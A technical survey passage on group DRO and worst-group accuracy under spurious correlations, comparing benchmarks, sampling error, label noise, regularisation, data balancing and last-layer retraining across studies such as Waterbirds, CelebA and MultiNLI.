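The FMoW score is the accuracy on the worst of five world regions. All five appear in the training data, but the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, and the gap between regions appears only on the later images. Group DRO can't correct a gap that is absent from the training loss. When Koh and colleagues added some of the later images to the training data, ERM's accuracy on the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%.

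Even the gain on CivilComments needs a qualification, since Koh and colleagues reached 69.2% simply by sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often.

Scores on these benchmarks have risen little since. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods, and the highest worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 72.9%. On Waterbirds the highest is 90.9%, slightly below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019. On CelebA it is 91.0%, compared with 88.9% in 2019. Labelling requirements have changed more than scores. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, while the methods with the best Waterbirds and CivilComments scores need group labels only for a validation set.

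A low score on the worst group can result from noisy data as well as from reliance on a spurious attribute or too few examples. Koh and colleagues considered including data on New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups. Training models only on the worst-served groups didn't help, and those groups made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing, and excluded the data set. They couldn't rule out a similar problem in CivilComments, where people may disagree more about comments on some identities than on others.

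### SubpopBench

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a much broader comparison, SubpopBench, in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. For each algorithm and data set, they tried 16 combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

They also wanted to know which kinds of shift the algorithms can handle. They treat an input $x$ as a combination of core features, which determine the label, and attributes $a$, which don't. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

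$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The core factor should be the same in training and test data, so trouble comes from the attribute factor or from $P(y)$, the frequency of the label. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of shift:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test data.
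- **Attribute imbalance:** some attribute values are much rarer than others in training.
- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training, as in the domain generalisation of WILDS.

Half of the data sets have more than one of these, and Waterbirds has the first three. Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the attribute and the label are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For Waterbirds, it is about 0.67, calculated from the training counts.

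One experiment split each network into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. It then balanced the data while training one part or the other. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

| Type of shift | Feature extractor trained on balanced data | Classifier trained on balanced data |
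|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For spurious correlations and class imbalance, ordinary training seems to produce good enough features, but the classifier uses them badly. Balancing didn't help at all when the attribute was new. In the full comparison of algorithms, results similarly improved consistently on spurious correlations and class imbalance, changed little on attribute imbalance and got slightly worse on attribute generalisation.

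Yang and colleagues' main results are for the setting they consider most realistic, in which the algorithms never receive the attributes, so group DRO has to use the classes as its groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5% over the 12 data sets, compared with 59.9% for ERM. Over half of that gain comes from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays on which worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. On Waterbirds group DRO reached only 73.1%, but it was not using the real groups. Yang and colleagues report that access to the attributes greatly improves it.

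CivilComments scores in SubpopBench also differ from those in WILDS because SubpopBench's version has 148,304 training comments instead of 269,038. ERM scores 63.2% in SubpopBench and 56.0% in WILDS.

Without attributes, researchers also can't use worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy, which needs only the labels, is a good substitute. Stopping when it peaked gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points lower on average than the best possible stopping point, compared with 15 points lower when overall accuracy was used.

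Their most important warning concerns the metric itself. Across the models they trained, higher worst-group accuracy went with higher adjusted accuracy but with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease:

| Classifier | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy on ill patients | Accuracy on healthy patients | Precision |
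|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| B | 85 | 135 | 85% | 85% | 39% |

With ill and healthy patients as the two groups, B has the higher worst-group accuracy by 25 points, but most of its positive results are wrong. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure the share of positive results that are wrong, because it is calculated separately for each group and doesn't depend on how many healthy patients there are for each ill one. Whether that share is acceptable depends on what happens after a positive result.

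### Sampling error in the worst group

A worst-group score often depends on very few test examples. Sagawa and colleagues don't state how many blond men are in the CelebA test set, but their results imply the number. All their worst-group test scores on CelebA are whole numbers of 180ths: 88.9% is 160 out of 180, 47.8% is 86 and 41.1% is 74. The standard error they give for 88.9% is 2.3 points, which fits the usual formula for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ examples:

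$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.889 \times 0.111}{180}} \approx 0.023$$

A score of 88.9% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 84% to 93%. Each photograph changes the score by more than half a point. In the same comparison, fixed weights scored 83.3%, which is ten fewer photographs classified correctly. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference of 5.6 points has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

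Later papers usually report a different kind of uncertainty, the spread between training runs with different random seeds. Jo and colleagues report 90.4% for their method on CelebA, with a spread of 0.5 points. But every run is tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men, and the sampling error for that score is about 2.2 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than the scores themselves, because all methods are tested on the same photographs and a few unusually hard ones lower every score. Sharing the photographs doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how a model will do on other blond men.

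Taking the minimum biases the result downwards, so the lowest measured score is on average below the true minimum. This happens because the lowest of several noisy scores is likely to be one that came out too low by chance. For groups of 180 examples that all have a true accuracy of 89%, the expected lowest score is roughly 87.7% with two groups, 86.6% with four and 84.9% with sixteen, if the errors are independent. The bias nearly disappears when one group is far worse than the others, because that group then has the lowest score in almost every sample.

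Taking the minimum of the measured group accuracies puts methods that work well at a slight disadvantage. ERM is typically much less accurate on one group than on the others, so its measured minimum is about right. Group DRO tends to bring the groups' losses together, which makes ties in accuracy more likely and the measured minimum too low. The effect should be small on CelebA, where the other groups have many more than 180 examples, and it can't explain a 40-point gap between methods. It matters more for data sets with many small groups.

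To reduce this noise in CivilComments-WILDS, Koh and colleagues tripled the size of the original test set, merged rare identities into larger categories and averaged results over five runs instead of three. Even so, a score of 70% on the smallest group, which contains 520 comments, has a standard error of 2 points. They didn't score comments that mention particular combinations of identities, because there are too few of them.

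### Wrong labels

Some labels in these data sets are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained image classification, cites earlier work that found errors in about 4% of CUB's species labels. The rate in Waterbirds is probably lower, because confusing two species of gull still gives the label "waterbird", but Jo and colleagues note that it also contains mislabelled images.

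Errors in the test labels limit the score that even a perfect classifier can reach. Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious attribute, is an extreme case because its makers deliberately changed 25% of the labels. A rule that always recognised the digit and ignored its colour would score about 75%. The best worst-group accuracy in the comparison by Jo and colleagues is 73.3%, which leaves only about two points to gain.

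Errors in the training labels are a particular problem for group DRO, because groups with noisy labels keep a high loss and so a high weight. Jo and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA:

| Labels flipped | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Jo and colleagues' method, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA | Jo and colleagues' method, CelebA |
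|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 87.6 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 87.9 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 85.3 | 54.8 | 78.2 |

The method weights each training image by how closely its features resemble those of a small reference set, mostly correctly labelled examples from rare groups. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" doesn't look like the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. The comparison favours the method a little, since its reference labels are assumed to be clean.

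Random labelling errors also do more damage in small groups. CelebA has tens of thousands of dark-haired men, so if annotators wrongly marked even 1% of them as blond, they would add hundreds of photographs to the blond men, a group of 1,387. Waterbirds avoids most of this problem because its makers chose each background after the labels were fixed. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird had a 95% chance of getting a water background, the same as any other bird with that label, so the original errors weren't concentrated in the smallest group.

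### Newer benchmarks and large pretrained models

The standard image benchmarks have only two classes and four groups, and their spurious attributes are easy to learn. Joshi and colleagues built two harder benchmarks, SpuCoAnimals with eight groups and SpuCoSun with sixteen, each with four classes. They tested eight methods on these, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and on UrbanCars, a recent data set with two classes and eight groups. They trained over 5,000 models.

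On SpuCoSun, ERM had an average accuracy of 96.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 29.3%. Sampling all groups equally often raised the worst-group accuracy to 69.9% but lowered the average to 79.1%, a much larger drop than on Waterbirds. All the methods were less effective at closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when there were more groups.

SpuCoSun also has a version whose spurious feature is quicker to learn. This matters for methods that have to guess the groups, typically from the examples a first model gets wrong early in training. One such method, Just Train Twice, reached 63.5% on the version with the quicker feature and 55.8% on the other.

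These benchmarks were all designed for models trained on the skewed data, but many people now use a large pretrained model without further training. Yang and colleagues had already found that image models pretrained on larger and more varied collections had consistently higher worst-group accuracy after further training. But *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that without further training, a version of CLIP, which matches images with text descriptions, had an average accuracy of 75.3% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. Two methods that adjust the model without using any labels from the data set raised worst-group accuracy to 59.2% and 64.9%.

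CLIP was not trained on the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, so that correlation can't explain its errors. It may have learned from web images that gulls appear near the sea. It may also not have learned which species count as waterbirds, or the pasted birds may be unlike the images it was trained on. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this last possibility for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. All the models tested still had significant gaps on Waterbirds when asked whether an image contained a waterbird, which *SpurLens* interprets as evidence of spurious correlations.

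The wording of the question can also vary. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) prompts Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, so its results measure something different from those of *SpurLens*. Users can only give such an instruction if they already know the spurious attribute.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) proposes a benchmark for such models. It covers many different spurious features and checks whether accuracy falls when they are present, without training the model on a particular task. It can also test whether learning to ignore some spurious features helps a model ignore others it has not seen in training. The benchmark is closer to how people use these models in 2026, but it lacks the fixed groups of label and attribute that worst-group accuracy depends on.

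## Why group DRO needs regularisation, and how simpler methods compare

A large neural network can usually fit every training example, including the ones that contradict a spurious correlation. This is a problem for group DRO, which relies only on training loss. Sagawa and colleagues had this problem in their first experiments and got good results only after they stopped the network from fitting the training set perfectly.

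### When every training loss is close to zero

The average training loss is the sum of the group losses, each weighted by the group's share of the data. Since no loss is negative, one group's part of that sum can't exceed the whole. If $\bar L$ is the average loss, then

$$\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta) \le \bar L(\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_g(\theta) \le \frac{n}{n_g}\,\bar L(\theta)$$

For the 56 waterbirds over land, $n/n_g$ is about 86, so if ERM brings the average loss down to 0.0001, the loss on that group is at most 0.0086. The average and worst-group objectives are then both close to zero, their lowest possible value. Group DRO's weights also barely change, because each update multiplies a weight by the exponential of a number close to zero.

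A group's loss on new data is its training loss plus its generalisation gap. When training losses are near zero, the loss on new data is almost entirely the gap, which can be far larger for a group of 56 images than for one of 3,498. Group DRO can't correct this difference because the difference doesn't appear in the training losses.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a model can fit a small group's training examples and still fail on new ones. A linear classifier receives one feature that determines the label, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. Trained with ERM, it uses the spurious feature to separate the common examples and memorises the exceptions by their noise. A new exception has different noise, so the classifier relies on the spurious feature and predicts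 the wrong label.

### The regularisation experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to stop a network from fitting every training example. An ℓ2 penalty discourages large parameters by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. The usual value of $\lambda$ for their image network is 0.0001, and they raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping ends training before the network fits all the training data. For the image tasks, they stopped after one pass through the training set, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

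The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for these 2019 models. "Default" means the settings that were standard for each network.

| Regularisation | Data set | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Default | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Default | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
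| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With default settings, the two methods perform the same on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI, as the vanishing-loss argument predicts. Sagawa and colleagues describe the unregularised models as performing similarly, but on Waterbirds group DRO is 17 points ahead, and the standard error of such a score is only about 2 points. This gap is consistent with the argument, because many different networks fit all the training images, and group DRO may reach a better one by giving the rare groups more weight early on, while their losses are still high.

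Regularisation alone makes ERM worse on the image tasks. A regularised network can't fit every training example, and errors on small groups add least to the average loss that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM misclassified 64% of its worst training group. If that group was the waterbirds over land, this is 36 images, less than 1% of the training set. The same mistakes would dominate group DRO's objective, so a network trained with group DRO has to make its errors elsewhere.

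In the regularised runs, group DRO's average test accuracy was at most 2.8 points below ERM's, and on Waterbirds with the strong ℓ2 penalty it was slightly higher. The form of regularisation matters. A stronger ℓ2 penalty didn't help the language network on MultiNLI, where the whole improvement came from early stopping.

### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation shrinks the generalisation gaps but doesn't make them equal. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Group DRO can therefore make the groups' training losses similar while their test error rates still differ widely, which matters for any comparison with equalised odds.

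The quantity to minimise is really the worst test loss, $\max_g\,[L_g(\theta) + \delta_g]$, where $L_g$ is now the training loss and $\delta_g$ the gap. The gap is unknown during training, so Sagawa and colleagues replace it with a rough estimate. Standard upper bounds on generalisation gaps shrink with the square root of the number of examples, which suggests $\delta_g \approx C/\sqrt{n_g}$ and gives

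$$\hat\theta_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

The constant $C$ represents the network's capacity to overfit, and the user chooses it using validation data. With $C = 2$, the adjustment adds 0.27 to the loss on waterbirds over land and 0.03 to the loss on landbirds over land. If both groups have the maximum adjusted loss at the solution, the smaller group's training loss must be 0.23 lower, which allows for its larger generalisation gap. Adding the same terms to ERM would not change its solution, because their average is a constant.

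On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best validation result came at $C = 2$, where the four group accuracies were roughly balanced. At $C = 4$, the small groups did better than the large ones, so the estimate was too high. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two photographs in a test group of 180. The smallest CelebA group has 1,387 training images, so the same $C$ adds much less to its loss than it does for the smallest Waterbirds group, and the penalty had already made the gaps more even.

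### Group DRO against upweighting

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting, a form of fixed weighting that samples every group equally often, to find out how much of the improvement comes just from giving small groups more weight. They searched the same ℓ2 strengths for both methods and stopped each run at its best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO, they also tuned $C$.

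| Data set | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: upweighting | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

On both image data sets, upweighting alone gives almost 90% of group DRO's improvement over ERM. Group DRO's lead over upweighting on Waterbirds is about twice its standard error, so it is slightly less likely to be due to chance than the lead on CelebA.

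On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting does slightly worse than ERM on both average and worst-group accuracy, and group DRO beats upweighting on the worst group by 12.9 points, about six standard errors. Upweighting samples the six groups equally, so the smallest group makes up a sixth of the training examples, up from 0.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think this puts too much emphasis on the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO instead raises a group's weight only as far as its loss requires.

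### Balancing the data

Idrissi and colleagues made a broader comparison that included four simple ways to balance the data. Two of them reweight, by drawing either classes or groups equally often. The other two subsample, by discarding examples at random until all classes or all groups are as small as the smallest one. Subsampling groups shrinks the datasets drastically, keeping 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA.

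They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings on each data set and ran every combination five times. The scores are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
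| Reweighting classes | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The three methods that train with group labels performed similarly on every data set except MultiNLI, where group DRO was 8.4 points ahead of the next best. Idrissi and colleagues point out that the spurious cue in MultiNLI, a negation word in the second sentence, is rare. It appears in only 7% of the training pairs, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation, but it also discards or gives little weight to most of the data that help a classifier learn those features.

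ERM does surprisingly well in this table, reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Both teams selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains much of the difference. Group DRO's lead over ERM on Waterbirds falls from 28 points to under 2. The table may slightly understate group DRO's performance, since Idrissi and colleagues don't list the group adjustment among the settings they tuned, and group DRO's Waterbirds score is below the 91.4% reported in 2019.

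The choice of settings depends on group labels in the validation set, and these mattered more than group labels in training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, group DRO's mean score fell by 14.9 points to 65.6%, well below the 73.5% that ERM reached with group labels for validation. When both methods had group labels for validation, reweighting classes, the best method without group labels in training, was only 4.3 points behind group DRO. If only a few hundred examples can be labelled by group, it is therefore probably better to use them for validation first.

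Their results also confirm that group DRO needs regularisation. When the search was restricted to models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points and group reweighting lost 12.0, but group subsampling lost only 1.5. Theory explains this for linear models. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, unregularised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class and depends only on those examples. Multiplying the weights of those examples by any positive number doesn't move the boundary, but deleting some of them can.

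Early stopping makes reweighting behave more like subsampling. One pass through CelebA with equal sampling from four groups draws about 40,700 images from each. It uses each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but includes only 43% of the 71,629 images of dark-haired women.

Subsampling groups was also the fastest method, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first. They also ask whether benchmarks that can be solved with a few hundred images are hard enough to tell methods apart.

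### Why discarding data can help

In standard learning theory, more data can only help. The usual bounds cover every classifier that fits the training set, and they get worse when examples are removed because more classifiers then fit. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, instead analyse the specific classifier that training picks, which is again the maximum-margin one.

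Suppose that there is one feature and two classes, with a common class centred at $-\mu$ and a rare class at $+\mu$, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum-margin threshold lies halfway between the highest example of the common class and the lowest example of the rare class. The largest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so with $p$ common and $m$ rare examples the threshold is near

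$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(-\mu+\sqrt{2\log p}\big)+\big(\mu-\sqrt{2\log m}\big)\Big]=\frac{\sqrt{2\log p}-\sqrt{2\log m}}{2}$$

The best threshold for the worse-off class is zero. With 10,000 common and 100 rare examples, the formula gives 0.63, because the most extreme examples in the larger sample lie further from their class mean and push the threshold towards the rare class. If $\mu$ is 3.5, the error on the rare class is about 0.2%, roughly nine times the error at a threshold of zero. Discarding 9,900 common examples makes the extremes of the two samples equally far from their class means on average, so the threshold moves back to around zero.

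The benefit of discarding data depends on the distribution having tails. Draws from a uniform distribution can't go past its edge, so the most extreme points of both samples are nearly the same whatever the sample sizes. Discarding data then doesn't help, and it can even do harm because a smaller sample gives a less precise estimate of the edge.

When groups rather than classes differ in size, the imbalance tilts the boundary. In a two-dimensional example, each group is a round cloud of points, with one dimension for the label and one for the spurious attribute. The centres of the common and rare clouds with the same label are $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ apart along the spurious dimension. If the common cloud's radius exceeds the rare cloud's by at least that distance, the rare cloud lies inside the common one. The rare examples then can't be among the nearest to the boundary, and Chaudhuri and colleagues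 prove that ERM converges to the classifier it would have learned without them, which uses the spurious feature. Subsampling makes the clouds the same size and has a lower worst-group error than ERM.

Chaudhuri and colleagues checked this on features that a network had learned from Waterbirds and CelebA, keeping only the four combinations of features that account for about 99% of the variance. Subsampling raised the worst-group accuracy of a linear classifier from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups' distributions also had long tails. These results fit the theory but don't show that long tails are the main cause. Chaudhuri and colleagues say only that the effect might contribute. The proofs cover linear classifiers on separable data.

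### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing only the last layer's training data avoids much of the harm from discarding examples. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first asked whether an ERM network that relies on backgrounds has learned to recognise birds at all. They tested networks on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

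| Share of training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds over land recognised the birds once the background was removed. It had the right features but gave the background too much weight. This suggests a repair that takes little compute, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. They train the network with ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with groups of equal size. To use more of the available data, they average the results from ten such sets.

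The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds (compared with a reported 91.4% for group DRO), 88.3% on CelebA (88.9%), 74.7% on MultiNLI (77.7%) and 70.1% on CivilComments (69.9%). The MultiNLI result is the most informative, because it is almost 6 points higher than Idrissi and colleagues achieved with subsampling, probably because the layers below the last still learn from all the data.

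Deep feature reweighting needs no group labels for the training set, but it trains on a validation set that has them. On Waterbirds, that validation set contains well over 100 waterbirds over land, at least twice as many as the training set. Part of the method's advantage over group DRO may therefore come from better data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on images already used for training worked significantly worse than retraining it on held-out images.

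A follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same test to networks trained with specialised methods. It retrained their last layers on held-out data without the spurious correlation, and found that ERM's features were highly competitive with those of group DRO. This suggests that group DRO mainly changes how a network uses its features.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar report in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that retraining the last layer can work well without group labels, and that in some cases a significant part of the gain comes from balancing only the classes rather than the groups. It makes sense that class balancing would help on data such as CelebA, where only 15% of the training images show blond people and the worst group belongs to that class.

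The approach fails if the useful features never reach the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the last layer's input contained too little information to tell cars from trucks reliably. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard key attributes towards the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers, and report significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

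### A comparison with very little data

All these comparisons use benchmarks with validation sets large enough to choose settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested what happens when the validation set is too small for that. Most of their data sets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups have 8 and 2. The tasks range from synthetic squares to faces and tumour slides. A ninth data set, of ovarian follicles, is larger and less skewed.

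For each data set they trained one ERM network from scratch and then applied every method to that network. Besides group DRO and deep feature reweighting, they tested three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions:

- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious attribute, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it.
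- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation** alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher checks whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

The table shows means over the nine data sets, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with correct group labels. They ranked the methods by adjusted accuracy.

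| Method | Mean adjusted accuracy | Mean worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest adjusted accuracy on six of the nine data sets. Unlike reweighting, it can create new examples for a group that has only eight. But it also benefited from a teacher network trained on balanced data. Delzer and Bender use this network as a stand-in for a human expert, so the result assumes that an expert is available to judge the altered images.

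The design put the two older methods at a disadvantage. On seven of the nine data sets, the ERM network already classified every training image correctly before the corrections began. Group DRO therefore started with almost no loss to reduce, the problem that Sagawa and colleagues had identified, although Delzer and Bender did use a strong penalty. Deep feature reweighting had the same difficulty, since its balanced set usually had only 32 images, which the network had already fitted. On the follicle data, it had 93 images per group, many of which the network still got wrong, and it achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods, 70.8%.

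Model selection was unreliable for all the methods. A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. In one search for the best layer to apply P-ClArC, the first layer did best on the validation data, but the sixth did best on the test set. Delzer and Bender used one network architecture and warn against treating their results as absolute rankings.

The original claim that group DRO needs regularisation has held up well, but the gains of 10 to 40 points over ERM depended partly on how thoroughly ERM was tuned. Simple balancing matches group DRO on the standard image tasks. The group DRO objective has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where the spurious cue is rare and full balancing discards most of the data. Even there, an ERM network with a retrained last layer comes within three points of group DRO.

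## How the choice of groups changes the result

In most of the experiments so far, each group was a combination of a label and an attribute, and researchers knew the attribute of every training example. With groups defined differently, group DRO can produce a very different model from the same data, and that model is sometimes no better than one trained with ERM.

### Groups formed from the attribute alone

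If the groups in CelebA depend on gender alone, blond men are only about 2% of their group, or 1,387 of the 68,261 men in the training set. A classifier that answers "not blond" for every man is therefore 98% accurate on men and 0% accurate on blond men. Accuracy on an attribute-only group is an average over its labels,

$$\text{acc}(\text{men}) = 0.02\,\text{acc}(\text{blond men}) + 0.98\,\text{acc}(\text{dark-haired men})$$

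so blond men can change it by at most two points.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ERM network's accuracy on each of the four CelebA groups. The last column below combines these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training data.

| | Blond | Dark-haired | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.2% | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Women | 89.1% | 95.1% | 93.6% |

Blond men have the highest error rate of the four groups, but women have a higher error rate than men overall. If the losses rank in the same order as the errors, group DRO with attribute-only groups would give more weight to women and less to men, including blond men.

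In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of group on about 100,000 tweets that annotators had labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful. A separate classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English. The annotators had labelled 65% of the tweets in White-aligned English normal, but only 21% of those in African American English, so a model can use dialect as a cue for abuse.

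ERM's worst accuracy over pairs of dialect and label was 34.3%. Group DRO raised it to 56.0% when trained on the sixteen pairs, but only to 35.2% when trained on the four dialects. Sampling the four dialects equally often gave 26.1%, worse than ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower with the sixteen pairs (70.1%) than with the four dialects (79.6%).

Attribute-only groups are a reasonable choice for finding out which people receive the most wrong answers overall, but they work poorly for removing a spurious correlation, because a model can rely on the correlation and still do well on every group.

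### Groups that can't improve

Attribute-only groups also differ in how low their loss can go. Suppose a model can tell whether a photograph shows a man or a woman but can't see the hair. The best it can do is to predict the share of blond people in each group. If that share is $p$, its cross-entropy loss is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is 0.10 for men and 0.55 for women, 24% of whom are blond. Real photographs do show hair, so the true minimum is far lower for both groups. But in tasks where the inputs carry little information about the label, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan, much of this difference can remain however good the model is.

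Wrong labels have a similar effect. If annotators mislabel a random 5% of one group and 25% of another, the lowest possible losses are $H(0.05) = 0.20$ and $H(0.25) = 0.56$. The first group's loss can then rise to 0.56 without affecting the group DRO objective.

Some evidence suggests that label errors are concentrated in particular places in the standard benchmarks. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examined why a group DRO model's most confident predictions had unexpectedly low accuracy in two MultiNLI groups. In a manual check of the 20 most confident examples from those groups, 17 had the wrong label. These examples were not a random sample, so they don't give the rate of label errors for the groups as a whole.

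The WILDS paper shows how to test for such a limit, using New York police data that it left out of the benchmark. It compares a model trained on stops of people of all races with one trained on the same number of stops of Black pedestrians only. With each model's threshold set so that it finds 60% of all weapons, the paper measures precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon.

| Trained on | Precision, Black | Precision, Hispanic | Precision, white |
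|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 13.5% | 18.3% | 36.2% |
| Black pedestrians only | 13.1% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

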